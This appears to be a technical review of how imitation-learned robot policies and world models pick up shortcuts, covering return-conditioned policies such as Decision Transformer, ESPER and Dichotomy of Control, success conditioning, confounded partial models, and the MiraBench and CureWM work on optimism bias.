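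Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, can learn shortcuts from demonstrations even though they start from large pretrained models. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which general-purpose robot policies tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored the instruction, and in which changes to the wording had little effect. One of those studies attributes this to the volume of visual input, which outweighs a short instruction. If each scene in the training data usually comes with the same task, a policy can predict the demonstrator's actions well without using the instruction. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in robot world models that respond weakly to changes in the action.

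According to Guo and colleagues, each of these shortcuts has so far needed its own remedy, and no remedy has been shown to work for another shortcut. The general alternative is to keep asking an expert, as DAgger does, but this is expensive. They regard causal confusion as a continuing hazard of imitation learning, whether researchers explain it by causality or by feedback.

Guo and colleagues' own example is a small network that corrects a large robot policy. When the robot is about to miss a socket, a human operator takes over. If the policy proposed action b and the operator chose h, the small network learns to output the correction h − b, which the robot then adds to b. If the network also receives b as an input, it can learn to predict h from the camera images and subtract b, so that b cancels out when the robot adds the correction. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to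 cloning the operator from scratch. The small network has to learn the whole task from a few interventions, without benefiting from the large policy's skill.

Their remedy is to hide b from the small network. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. This figure compares the corrected policy with the uncorrected one, so by itself it does not show how much hiding b contributed. Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data removes the shortcut, and their proof supports this for the cancellation. But the cancellation does harm mainly because the network is small and the corrections are few. With enough capacity and data, a clone of the operator would also insert the plug, much as Spencer and colleagues would expect.

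## Conditioning on the outcome one wants

Even an imitator that sees everything the expert saw and relies on the right cues copies the expert's mistakes. Return conditioning is meant to leave those mistakes out. An operator requests a return, and the model imitates the recorded behaviour that obtained it. This can fail even with a complete and unlimited log, because some high returns came from bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

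### How a request changes the policy

Write β(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. For a model with memory, such as Decision Transformer, s stands for the whole history. The probability that the behaviour policy takes a and then obtains return r is β(a | s) · P(R = r | s, a). The same probability equals P(R = r | s) · P(a | s, R = r), which counts how often the return occurs and then how often a came before it. Setting the two expressions equal gives

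P(a | s, R = r) = β(a | s) · P(R = r | s, a) / P(R = r | s)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that return-conditioned training approaches with unlimited data. This policy reweights the recorded choices by how often each led to the requested return. If that return follows 30% of left turns at a junction but only 10% of all choices there, the policy turns left three times as often as the recorded drivers did.

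An action that never occurs in the log has β = 0, so its probability is zero whatever return is requested. The formula weights each action by how often it led to the requested return, not by its average return.

### A gamble that looks like a good decision

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the consequence with a game that consists of one choice.

| Action | Payoff | Average |
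|---|---|---|
| Wild bet | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Mild bet | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe option | always 1 | 1 |

The policy that collected the data chose each action a third of the time and earned −2.17 on average. In 600 recorded games, a return of 1 occurs about 300 times, 100 after the mild bet and 200 after the safe option. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the mild bet a third of the time. It earns ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17 on average, although always choosing the safe option would earn 1 every time.

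Asking for a higher return makes the result worse. Only the wild bet paid 5, so a model asked for 5 always chooses it and loses 5 on average, more than twice the average loss from the random choices in the log. Asking for −15, the largest loss, produces the same policy. No request makes the model choose the safe option every time.

The behaviour policy chose at random, so there is no hidden confounding and the log shows the true effect of each action. Averaging the payoffs for each action is therefore enough to find the safe option. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates such averages, scored 1.0 in the experiments of Paster and colleagues, while Decision Transformer's best result was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs. The recordings that ended with a return of 1 contain no lost bets, so a model conditioned on that return imitates players who seem always to win. The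 operator's request serves as false evidence about the dice, as the model's own choice did about the boxes in the prize-or-frog game.

The flaw was easy to miss because the usual tests involve little randomness. In the simulated robot tasks and Atari games where Decision Transformer did well, a sequence of actions that succeeded once will nearly always succeed again.

### When a request is safe

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the request. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and f(s) is the return requested in state s. They assume that:

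- in every starting state, the behaviour policy obtains the requested return with probability at least α (return coverage);
- each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and departs from them with probability at most ε (near-determinism);
- the request falls by exactly the reward received at each step (consistent targets).

If J is the policy's true average return, then

average of f(s₁) − J ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

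If the environment is perfectly deterministic, except perhaps for a random starting state, ε is zero and the policy obtains what the operator requests. If the operator also knows the best achievable return, and the log contains it, the policy is optimal.

A little randomness can make the guarantee useless if the requested return is rare. With H = 10 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if one recording in ten obtained the requested return. If only one in a hundred did, it allows 10.2 points, which is more than the policy could lose and so guarantees nothing.

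Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no target return produces a good policy. Suppose a good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, a bad arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the behaviour policy pulls the good arm only 1% of the time. In 10,000 pulls, the good arm gives on average 99 rewards from 100 pulls, and the bad arm gives 99 rewards from 9,900 pulls. Half of the rewards therefore come from the bad arm, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 pulls each arm half the time. Its average return is 0.5, whereas always pulling the good arm would give 0.99. The only other return in the log is 0, and conditioning on 0 selects the bad arm almost every time. With a target of 1, the model falls short of the target by 0.5, close to the theorem's upper bound of 0.525.

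Return coverage is still necessary in deterministic environments. In another of their examples, the first decision leads to one of two roads. Each correct move earns a point on the good road and half a point on the poor one, and a wrong move ends the scoring. The behaviour policy makes the correct move 10% of the time on the good road and 50% of the time on the poor one. A return of 3 needs three correct moves on the good road, with probability 0.001, or six on the poor road, with probability 0.016. Conditioning on a return of 3 therefore favours the poor road by about sixteen to one. It favours the good road only for returns that are impossible on the poor road, and those are so rare that, with 20-step episodes, about ten billion recordings would be needed.

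### Joining parts of different recordings

The quickest way to a good policy is often to join the start of one recording to the end of another, which researchers call trajectory stitching. Suppose half of the recorded drives from town A pass through junction B, and all of those then turn into a dead end. Other drives start in town C, pass through B and reach the goal, for a return of 1. No recording goes from A to the goal, but the log contains drives from A to B and from B to the goal.

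Dynamic programming, the technique behind Conservative Q-Learning and most older methods, finds the route by working backwards. The drives from C show that B is worth 1 to a driver who takes the right exit, so a turn from A to B is also worth 1. Return conditioning compares whole recordings, and every drive from A had a return of 0, so a request for 1 in town A matches nothing in the log. A request for 0 sends half the cars to B and then into the dead end. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning cannot, in general, stitch recordings together, even with unlimited data.

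A model's memory can make the problem worse. Raising the request to 1 at junction B would help a model whose input is only the junction, but not one whose input also includes the trip from A, because no recorded driver from A ever took the right exit. In a simulated navigation task, a return-conditioned network without memory did almost as well as dynamic programming when its usual behaviour happened to lead to the junction, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The network without memory also failed after the researchers added recordings that led elsewhere from the start.

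Dynamic programming does better than return conditioning on some tasks and worse on others. It was clearly better in mazes where the recorded behaviour was very random and good routes had to be pieced together. With only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand handling a pen, Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned method, did better than both dynamic programming methods tested, one of which was unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend return conditioning for nearly deterministic tasks with good data because it is simple.

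In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) achieve stitching by no longer requiring consistent targets. At each step, their method requests the highest return that any recording obtained from the present state onwards. In the example, the request is 0 in town A and rises to 1 at junction B, so every car that reaches B goes on to the goal. Half of the cars still take the wrong turn in A, because all the recordings from there have the same return of 0. An extended version looks several steps ahead, and Liu and colleagues prove that with enough steps it finds the best policy that the log supports.

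The method assumes a deterministic environment when it treats the highest recorded return as reliably achievable. In the gambling game that return is 5, and requesting it selects the wild bet. For less predictable environments, Liu and colleagues estimate the target with a form of regression that favours high returns without simply taking the maximum.

### Removing luck from the request

Paster and colleagues ask which goals a model of this kind can reach every time, and call such goals consistently achievable. A goal may be a return, a final position or any other property of a recording. They prove that a goal found in the log is consistently achievable if and only if

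P(next state | history, action, goal reached) = P(next state | history, action)

In words, learning that a recording reached the goal must reveal nothing about how the environment responded to the actions. The mild bet breaks this condition because it wins half the time overall but always wins among the recordings with a return of 1. An earlier draft of the theorem used only the latest state and action in place of the history, until Dichotomy of Control, discussed below, gave a counterexample. The corrected theorem requires the whole history and a policy with memory.

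Their method, ESPER, replaces the return of each recording with a number that satisfies the condition, at least approximately. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the recordings into clusters. Training rewards it if the cluster label helps a second network to predict the actions, and penalises it if the label helps a third network to predict the next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
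3. A policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and this average.

In the gambling game, the clusters should correspond to the three actions, since a label that also revealed the payoff would be penalized. Every wild bet is then assigned −5, whether it won or lost, every mild bet −2.5, and every safe choice 1. A request for 1 therefore selects the safe option. In a deterministic environment, each recording can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

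Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on two larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half the log came from a strong player and half from one that only stacked pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block them. The other game was a shortened version of the tile puzzle 2048, in which each move adds a tile in a random place and the agent earns a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile.

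| Best average return | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's published score in Connect Four is inconsistent, at 0.8 in the results table but at most 0.2 in the text. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, and ESPER scored higher than all of these. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not improve the return-conditioned model, as one would expect if the problem is conditioning on return rather than estimation error. With more data, the returns ESPER achieved came closer to those requested.

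ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) also note in *Dichotomy of Control* that two very different behaviors can have the same average return. When they do, requesting that average produces a blend of the two.

Dichotomy of Control avoids the blend by conditioning on a learned code z, which summarises what happens later in a recording, instead of on a number. The constraint on z uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another:

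I(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and I(next state; z | history, action) = 0

The code is allowed to describe what the agent went on to do, but not chance events in the environment. A separate network learns the average return V(z) for each code z. To act, the system generates many codes, keeps the one with the highest V(z), and imitates the behaviour it describes. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's average return is then V(z), provided that training is perfect and the environment responds to actions as it did in the log. In their example, one action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. Conditioning on a return of 100 selects the first action, whose average return is 1, whereas choosing the highest V(z) selects the second.

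Dichotomy of Control did not test its method on gambling, Connect Four or 2048, so the results do not show which of the two repairs is better. On bandits like the one where no target return worked, the method came close to the best possible reward, while return conditioning still did not favor either arm. On a slippery grid and on simulated robots with added noise, its advantage over Decision Transformer was greatest where the data were poor or the task was hard. The method does not stitch parts of different trajectories into a better one.

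For games against an opponent, *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) removes luck more harshly, by labeling each recorded move with the return it would obtain against the opponent's best replies. If an opponent decides how each bet turns out, the labels in the gambling game are −15, −6 and 1, and a request for 1 again selects the safe option. But this method also rules out gambles worth taking, such as an even chance of 100 or nothing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels recordings similarly for games that involve both an opponent and chance.

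### Why imitating success can still improve a policy

Developers continue to use methods of this kind widely, and often with good results. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why, for the case where each recording simply succeeds or fails. The procedure is to keep the successes and imitate them. If Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the overall chance of success from s, the new policy is

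π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

This is the earlier formula, with "success" as the requested return. If the agent follows π₊ for one step and the old policy afterwards, its chance of success is the average of Q² under the old policy divided by the average of Q, which is V. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this chance is at least V. The same holds at every later step, and Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

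The proof also shows that the one-step gain, as a fraction of V, equals the variance of Q across the old policy's actions divided by V². Russo calls this quantity action-influence, because it measures how much the choice of action affected the chance of success. In his example, the behaviour policy pulls two arms equally often, and they succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Imitating the successes means pulling the better arm with probability 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005, which is 1% of the possible improvement. The formula gives the same gain, since the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001 and V is 0.5.

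Russo connects this with trust-region methods, which look for the largest estimated improvement within a fixed distance of the current policy. Success conditioning turns out to be the exact solution of such a problem. The distance is the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ_a β(a | s) · (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)²

averaged over the states that successful recordings visit. The permitted distance is the average action-influence over the same states, so the log sets the limit and the designer has nothing to choose. This distance heavily penalises a large probability for an action that was rare in the log, but permits dropping a common one. It also equals the estimated gain, which gives engineers a useful check. They can calculate how far the policy moved without any new trials, and a policy that hardly moved has hardly improved.

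In the bandit where no target yields the best policy, the behaviour policy earns 0.0198 and the conditioned policy earns 0.5, about 25 times as much. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the conditioned policy with the best policy and find a large loss, while Russo compares it with the behaviour policy and finds a large gain. Both are right, and which comparison matters depends on whether the developer can repeat the process.

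Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, answer a question Russo had left open. They prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. In that bandit, each round multiplies the odds of the good arm by 99, so two rounds take the odds from 1 to 99, to even, to 99 to 1. With Russo's two arms, each round multiplies the odds by only 1.02, so the better arm takes about 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99%.

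Brun and Sun assume exact success rates for the current policy in every round. One log can provide these rates if the task involves a single decision. But when there are many decisions, the chance of success after an action depends on what the policy does later, so a fixed log directly supports only the first round, and each later round needs new trials or a reliable way to estimate their results.

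Language models are also a favourable case for the first round. Developers often have a model write many answers and then train on the correct ones. Adding a given word to a text always gives the same longer text, so, as Russo points out, the environment produces no lucky transitions that the new policy would fail to repeat.

### A high target is a proxy for a high average

Imitating success never lowers the probability of whatever counts as success, but it can lower the average return. In the gambling game, requesting a return of 5 raises the probability of obtaining 5 from one in six to one in two. The average return still falls from −2.17 to −5, because the policy was conditioned on obtaining 5 and not on improving the average.

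Russo describes a way to label recordings so that an action's success rate reflects its average return. The method rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each recording as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling game, a return of 5 is always marked as a success, −15 never is, and 1 is with probability 0.8. The average rescaled returns are 0.5 for the wild bet, 0.625 for the mild bet and 0.8 for the safe option, and the new policy chooses the actions in proportion to these averages.

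| What counts as success | Wild bet | Mild bet | Safe option | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the log) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −2.17 |
| Faithful label | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | −1.69 |
| Return of at least 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.38 |
| Return of exactly 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Return of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The faithful label is safe, but requesting exactly 1 gains about four times as much over the log. That request, which Paster and colleagues present as a failure, is a failure only compared with the guaranteed 1 that the model could have obtained.

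Russo gives an exact formula for the trade-off. The gain from a proxy equals the gain from the faithful label multiplied by how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions and by how well its ranking of the actions correlates with their true averages. For a request of exactly 1, these factors are about 4.3 and 0.995. For a request of 5, the separation rises to 7.4 but the correlation falls to −0.81, so the harm is six times the faithful label's benefit.

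He shows the same pattern in a simulation with 100 arms. Ninety-nine give rewards close to 0 or close to 1, with an average of 0.5, and one reliably gives about 0.9. As the threshold for success rises, the reliable arm at first stands out more clearly, and the policy improves faster than it would with the faithful label. Beyond a certain point, only the erratic arms give rewards high enough to count as success, and the policy becomes worse than the recorded behaviour. An operator who does not know how the rewards vary cannot tell where that point is.

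### Requests that the model ignores

Operators often request a higher return than any recorded trajectory achieved, hoping that the network will extrapolate. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simple return-conditioned network can then perform much worse, especially if most of its data had low returns, while Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady. They suspected that an unusual request could have little effect on Decision Transformer's output because the model receives the request as a separate token. When they merged the request with the state, so that the model had to process both together, its performance also collapsed when the requested return was high.

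Their fix gives high-return recordings more weight and trains the network to respond to an excessively high requested return as it would to the best recordings. On simulated walking robots, this raised the average score of the simple network by 18% and that of Decision Transformer by 8%, without tuning the requested return. The fix prevents performance from collapsing but does not help the model obtain returns higher than those in the data.

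Disregarding the request also takes away the operator's control. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared several versions of Decision Transformer and found a wide gap between requested and obtained returns. On the running robot HalfCheetah, changing the request made almost no difference. Redundant input may be part of the problem. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that feeding the model all its earlier requests, instead of just the current one, is unnecessary in theory and harmful in practice.

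Yang and Zhang train a second network to estimate the value of each action. During training, they shift the request up or down at random and penalise the policy if the estimated value of its action moves the other way. The resulting policy follows requests much more closely, and it could run at different requested speeds without further training. They prove that, if the log covers all possible actions, the policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value when the request is very high. The value network learns by dynamic programming, which return conditioning was designed to avoid, so the method again depends on accurate value estimates.

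### When the successful expert knew more

Russo's guarantee also assumes that the behaviour policy chose each action based on the recorded state. He notes that the state can include the whole history, which covers logs that mix several policies. But the guarantee does not cover an expert who used unrecorded information.

In the prize-or-frog game, every recording of the expert is a success, so filtering for successes removes nothing. A model trained on these recordings still opens each box half the time and succeeds half the time, whereas the expert always succeeded.

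Russo's theorem remains true, but its premise fails. In the log, each box has a success rate of 1, which is P(success | a), while a blind agent succeeds with probability P(success | do(a)) = ½. His check on the policy's movement does not reveal the problem either. The calculated action-influence is zero and the policy has not moved, which should mean that nothing has changed. But the agent has lost the match between its choices and the prize, and the log does not record that match.

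In the icy-road example, success conditioning even raises the accident rate slightly. If success means a trip without an accident, the log contains 4,545 successful slow trips and 4,715 successful fast ones, so the conditioned policy drives fast 51% of the time instead of 50%. Based on the accident rates in the log, this change should lower the accident rate slightly. For a car that cannot see the ice, however, it raises the rate from 0.110 to 0.111, compared with 0.074 for the human driver.

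ESPER and Dichotomy of Control do not help, because they remove the effect of luck but not of the expert's private knowledge. Sorting the prize recordings by box gives two clusters, each with an average return of 1. The consistency proof for Dichotomy of Control assumes that rewards depend on actions in the same way in the environment as in the data, which is false once a blind agent replaces the expert. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the same mismatch for single decisions, where the past agent could use a factor missing from the log and the new policy sees only the recorded context. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers generally assume there are no such factors when the agent chooses its own actions, but that they can arise in passively collected data, because the learner did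 not control the behaviour policy.

The premise holds again if the agent gathers the data itself, for example if the car that cannot see the ice picks its own speeds at random. One round of success conditioning on this data lowers the accident rate from 0.110 to 0.107, and further rounds bring it towards 0.055, the rate for driving slowly everywhere.

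## Learned simulators that misjudge the effect of actions

A world model can be wrong about the effects of an agent's actions even when it is trained on the agent's own data. Such data are free of hidden confounding only if the model receives everything the agent used to choose its actions, and many models omit some of it to save computation. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows how planning with such a model can go wrong.

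Partial models predict future rewards from the current state and a sequence of planned actions, without generating everything the agent would observe. Generating images for every step is slow, and most of the detail is irrelevant to the decision. MuZero, a planning system that mastered chess and Go, uses a partial model.

### The bear in the forest

In one example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It can hug the bear or run away. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" therefore has an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25.

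Suppose the agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but does the opposite 10% of the time to explore. In 1,000 visits it hugs about 450 teddies and 50 grizzlies, so a hug earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 on average. A partial model that receives the planned actions but not the bear learns this average. It is correct for the agent's past hugs, because the agent usually saw a teddy before hugging, but too high for a planner at home that has not yet seen the bear.

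Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a sure reward of 0.6. A forest visit earns at most 0.5 on average, even if the agent always reacts correctly to the bear. But the planner uses the model's estimate of 0.85, so it chooses the forest. The error grows as the agent improves, because an agent that never hugs a grizzly produces data in which every hug earns 1. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the model's values for 500 randomly generated behaviour policies. They also mention a medical example, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

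Choosing actions at random would break the link between hugs and teddies, but in a complicated environment a random agent seldom reaches the situations that matter. Predicting the reward for a fixed sequence of interventions gives the correct 0.25, but ignores that the agent will see the bear before it has to choose. If staying at home gave a reward of 0.4, a planner restricted to fixed sequences would stay there, even though visiting the forest and reacting to the bear would give 0.5.

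They correct this with a back-door adjustment that uses the agent's internal computation. What the agent saw can influence its action only through that computation, so the model needs to record only one quantity, z, through which the influence passes. This could be the agent's whole internal state, its action probabilities, or, most simply, the action it intended before exploration changed it. With the intended action as z, the model learns how often each intention arises in the forest and what follows each combination of intended and executed action.

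| Intended action | Executed action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 1 |
| Hug | Run | 0 |
| Run | Hug | −0.5 |
| Run | Run | 0 |

Each intention arises half the time. If ψ(a | z) is a new rule for turning intentions into actions, its value is

Σ_z P(z) Σ_a ψ(a | z) · E[reward | z, a]

Following every intention is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and always hugging is worth 0.25. Both values are correct, and the planner stays at home because that is worth 0.6. The method also works with a badly behaved agent. If the agent always intends to hug the grizzly and run from the teddy, the planner can do the opposite of each intention and earn 0.5. If the intentions are random, they carry no information about the bear, and the best rule is to hug every time. Exploration is essential because without it the data would contain no cases where the intended and executed actions differ.

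In tests with learned models and an exhaustive search, the agent kept going to the forest when it planned with the uncorrected model. In a small version of Pac-Man, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward than planning with the corrected one, although both had learned from the same policy's data. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared on the left or right at random, the corrected model generated food at the end of about half its predicted runs, which is the right proportion, while the uncorrected model generated it too often. The effect was weaker with MuZero's own search method. The correction covers only changes of policy, so it does not help if the environment changes, for example if the bears start to behave differently.

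### When the intention is out of reach

Engineers can log the intended action of an agent they built, but not that of a doctor whose treatment depended on an unrecorded judgement of the patient's risk. For that case, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxy variables, which are recorded quantities that reflect the hidden one. If a patient's risk stays the same throughout treatment, earlier and later health readings both reflect it. The method arranges the probabilities of successive readings in matrices and inverts them to recover the rewards that a policy unable to observe the risk would obtain. It fails if the hidden factor changes at random at every step, because earlier readings then contain no information about its present value.

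The evidence for the method is weak. In a simulation of intensive care, it obtained about 1.4% more reward than uncorrected learning and predicted more accurately several hours ahead. But the proof requires an invertible matrix linking the visible states to the full states, and the simulation's matrix has no inverse because there are four visible health states and eight combinations of health and risk. The method also corrects only the rewards, so it still predicts the patient's next state from the doctor's log without adjustment.

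### Fitting demonstrations without learning what actions do

Recordings of robots often have poor action coverage, even when nothing is hidden. Most show a person or program completing a task, and few show a missed grasp or a dropped cup. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can fit such data perfectly while ignoring the actions.

If the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x, then any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action has the same training loss as h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which ignores it, because the two make the same prediction on each recorded example. If every demonstration succeeds, an even simpler solution is to always predict success.

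This solution fails when the data show one action succeeding and another failing in the same situation. A predictor that ignores the action can then do no better than assign each outcome a probability of ½, as with the braking car at the junction, whereas one that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. The proof shows only that an action-blind fit is possible, and a real network may learn something about an untried action from similar situations elsewhere in the data.

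Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MiraBench* that robot models still respond somewhat to the action, but that a strong bias towards predicting success outweighs this response. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the opening image alone makes success 99 times as likely as failure. A badly aimed grasp should make failure almost certain, but the model has learned to shift the odds towards failure by only a factor of 10. The odds of success are then still 9.9 to 1, a probability of 91%, so the model will usually generate a video of a cup rising with the gripper.

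Their benchmark, MiraBench, measures how often this happens. It keeps the opening scene fixed and alters a successful action sequence in one of six ways: the gripper holds too weakly, releases too early, lets the object slip while carrying it, loses steady contact, tilts at the wrist, or overshoots on the approach. Optimism bias is the fraction of these failing sequences for which the model predicts success. The researchers scored the predictions automatically, using evaluator models validated against 16,704 human judgements of 906 generated videos. They tested 12 model configurations and found optimism bias throughout. The realism of a model's video was a poor predictor of whether it followed the action, and larger models did not reliably follow it better.

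A low bias score is not sufficient, because a model would have no optimism bias if it predicted failure for everything or if its videos were too blurred to show a recognisable success. MiraBench therefore also checks physical consistency and whether the model follows ordinary, successful actions. A planner needs predictions that differ between good and bad actions. A model is failure-insensitive if it cannot distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail in the same situation, whether it predicts success or failure for both.

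### Making failures out of successes

Xu and colleagues looked for failure insensitivity in four released models and then tried to repair it. One model, Cosmos Policy, proposes a robot's actions, predicts the resulting images, and assigns them a value that should reflect success. Using a version trained for a two-armed robot, the researchers froze the actions, reversed their order, or opened both grippers. Each change moved the average predicted value by less than 0.01. They did not carry out the altered actions, so the test shows that the predicted value responds weakly to actions, but not how often the model's predictions are wrong.

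The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, the released version of Cosmos Policy completed 98.4% of tasks, but its values separated successful from failing action sequences with an AUROC of 0.497. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model can complete tasks without accurate values because it chooses its actions by imitation, which doesn't require predicting their consequences.

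The repair, CureWM, creates the missing contrasts:

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing.
2. Apply one of MiraBench's six alterations at the appropriate moment, at several levels of severity. Leave all earlier actions unchanged.
3. Carry out the altered sequence from the original starting position, in the simulator or on a real robot, and record what happens.
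4. Add both the failures and the surviving successes to the original data, and continue training the released model with its usual loss.

Training includes a type of alteration only if its overall failure rate never falls as severity increases. Failed sequences get a target value of zero, and successful ones keep the model's usual targets.

Carrying out the altered actions matters because many of them do no harm. Of the 1,680 altered sequences held out for testing on LIBERO-Goal, 1,196 still completed the task. Even at the highest severity, making the object slip caused 5 failures in 56 attempts, while a weak grip caused 40. When the researchers skipped this step and labelled every altered training sequence as a failure, the model learned to give low values to successes too. On the test sequences, the gap between the average values of successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282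 when the labels were correct.

For LIBERO, CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes, all from LIBERO-Goal, to 2,000 official recordings. The table compares CureWM with the same model trained for equally long on the official recordings alone. Optimism is the share of failures that receive a value above 0.5, and false alarms are successes that receive a value of 0.5 or less.

| Suite | Optimism, official data → CureWM | AUROC | False alarms | Tasks completed |
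|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 96.4% → 94.8% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% | 95.6% → 96.2% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% | 99.0% → 99.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

The 30.2% for LIBERO-Goal comes from the best of four training runs. The others gave 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, for an average of 38%.

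On LIBERO-10, the model was optimistic about only 2.5% of the failures, but this figure is misleading on its own because the model gave nearly everything a low value, including 99% of the successes. CureWM made no real difference there. On LIBERO-Goal, it improved discrimination but also raised false alarms, mostly because of one alteration. When the wrist tilted, AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the share of successes mistaken for failures also rose, from 35% to 68%. The model had apparently learned to treat a tilted wrist as a sign of failure without learning how much tilt still allows success. For weak grips, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 with hardly any more false alarms. Detection of unsteady contact stayed at chance level, and the original model already detected overshooting well.

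Most of the tests also used demonstrations that both models had seen in unaltered form in the official data. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations new to the models. Optimism on those 53 failures fell from 28% to 11%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

### Repair on a real arm

The researchers also tested CureWM on a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The model in this test, Ctrl-World, generates video and assigns no value. They used a compressed representation of the images to compare each prediction's final images with recordings of the real success and the real failure, and counted the prediction as optimistic if it was closer to the success.

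The researchers altered 40 scripted demonstrations to produce 107 failures and 33 successes, and reserved ten demonstrations for testing. They ran two rounds of 15 failing sequences each. A model trained further on successful demonstrations alone was optimistic about 27 of the 30 sequences (90%). With CureWM, this fell to 10 (33%), and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90. In one failing sequence, the robot lets go of the cup. The original model generated the gripper still holding it, while the repaired model generated the release.

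Three people judged the videos from the first round without knowing which model had made each one. They saw success in 8 of the original model's 15 predictions and in none of CureWM's, whereas the image comparison had counted 13 and 6. The automatic measure therefore overstates both models' optimism, but CureWM was also less optimistic by the human count.

The sample is small, and CureWM had more data than the comparison model. Giving that model the 24 altered successes from the training set did not make its predictions less optimistic, which suggests that CureWM's improvement came mostly from the failures. The failures helped only with the task they came from. Repairing the model with failures from the cup task produced almost no improvement when the arm had to pick up a cube, while failures with the cube helped somewhat.

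### Why ordinary failures taught less

Running a robot policy and collecting the failures it makes anyway would take less effort. Xu and colleagues ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes on LIBERO-Goal and obtained 238 failures, more than 60% of them in two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations. Both training sets had the same number of failures per task and the same added successes, and the length of training was the same for both models.

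| Training data | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official recordings only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures mainly made the model predict worse outcomes in general. This may be because they offered no close comparisons. About half had a matching success from the same starting position, but the two runs always diverged at the first action. An altered demonstration matches its original until the mistake, so fewer other differences could explain the result.

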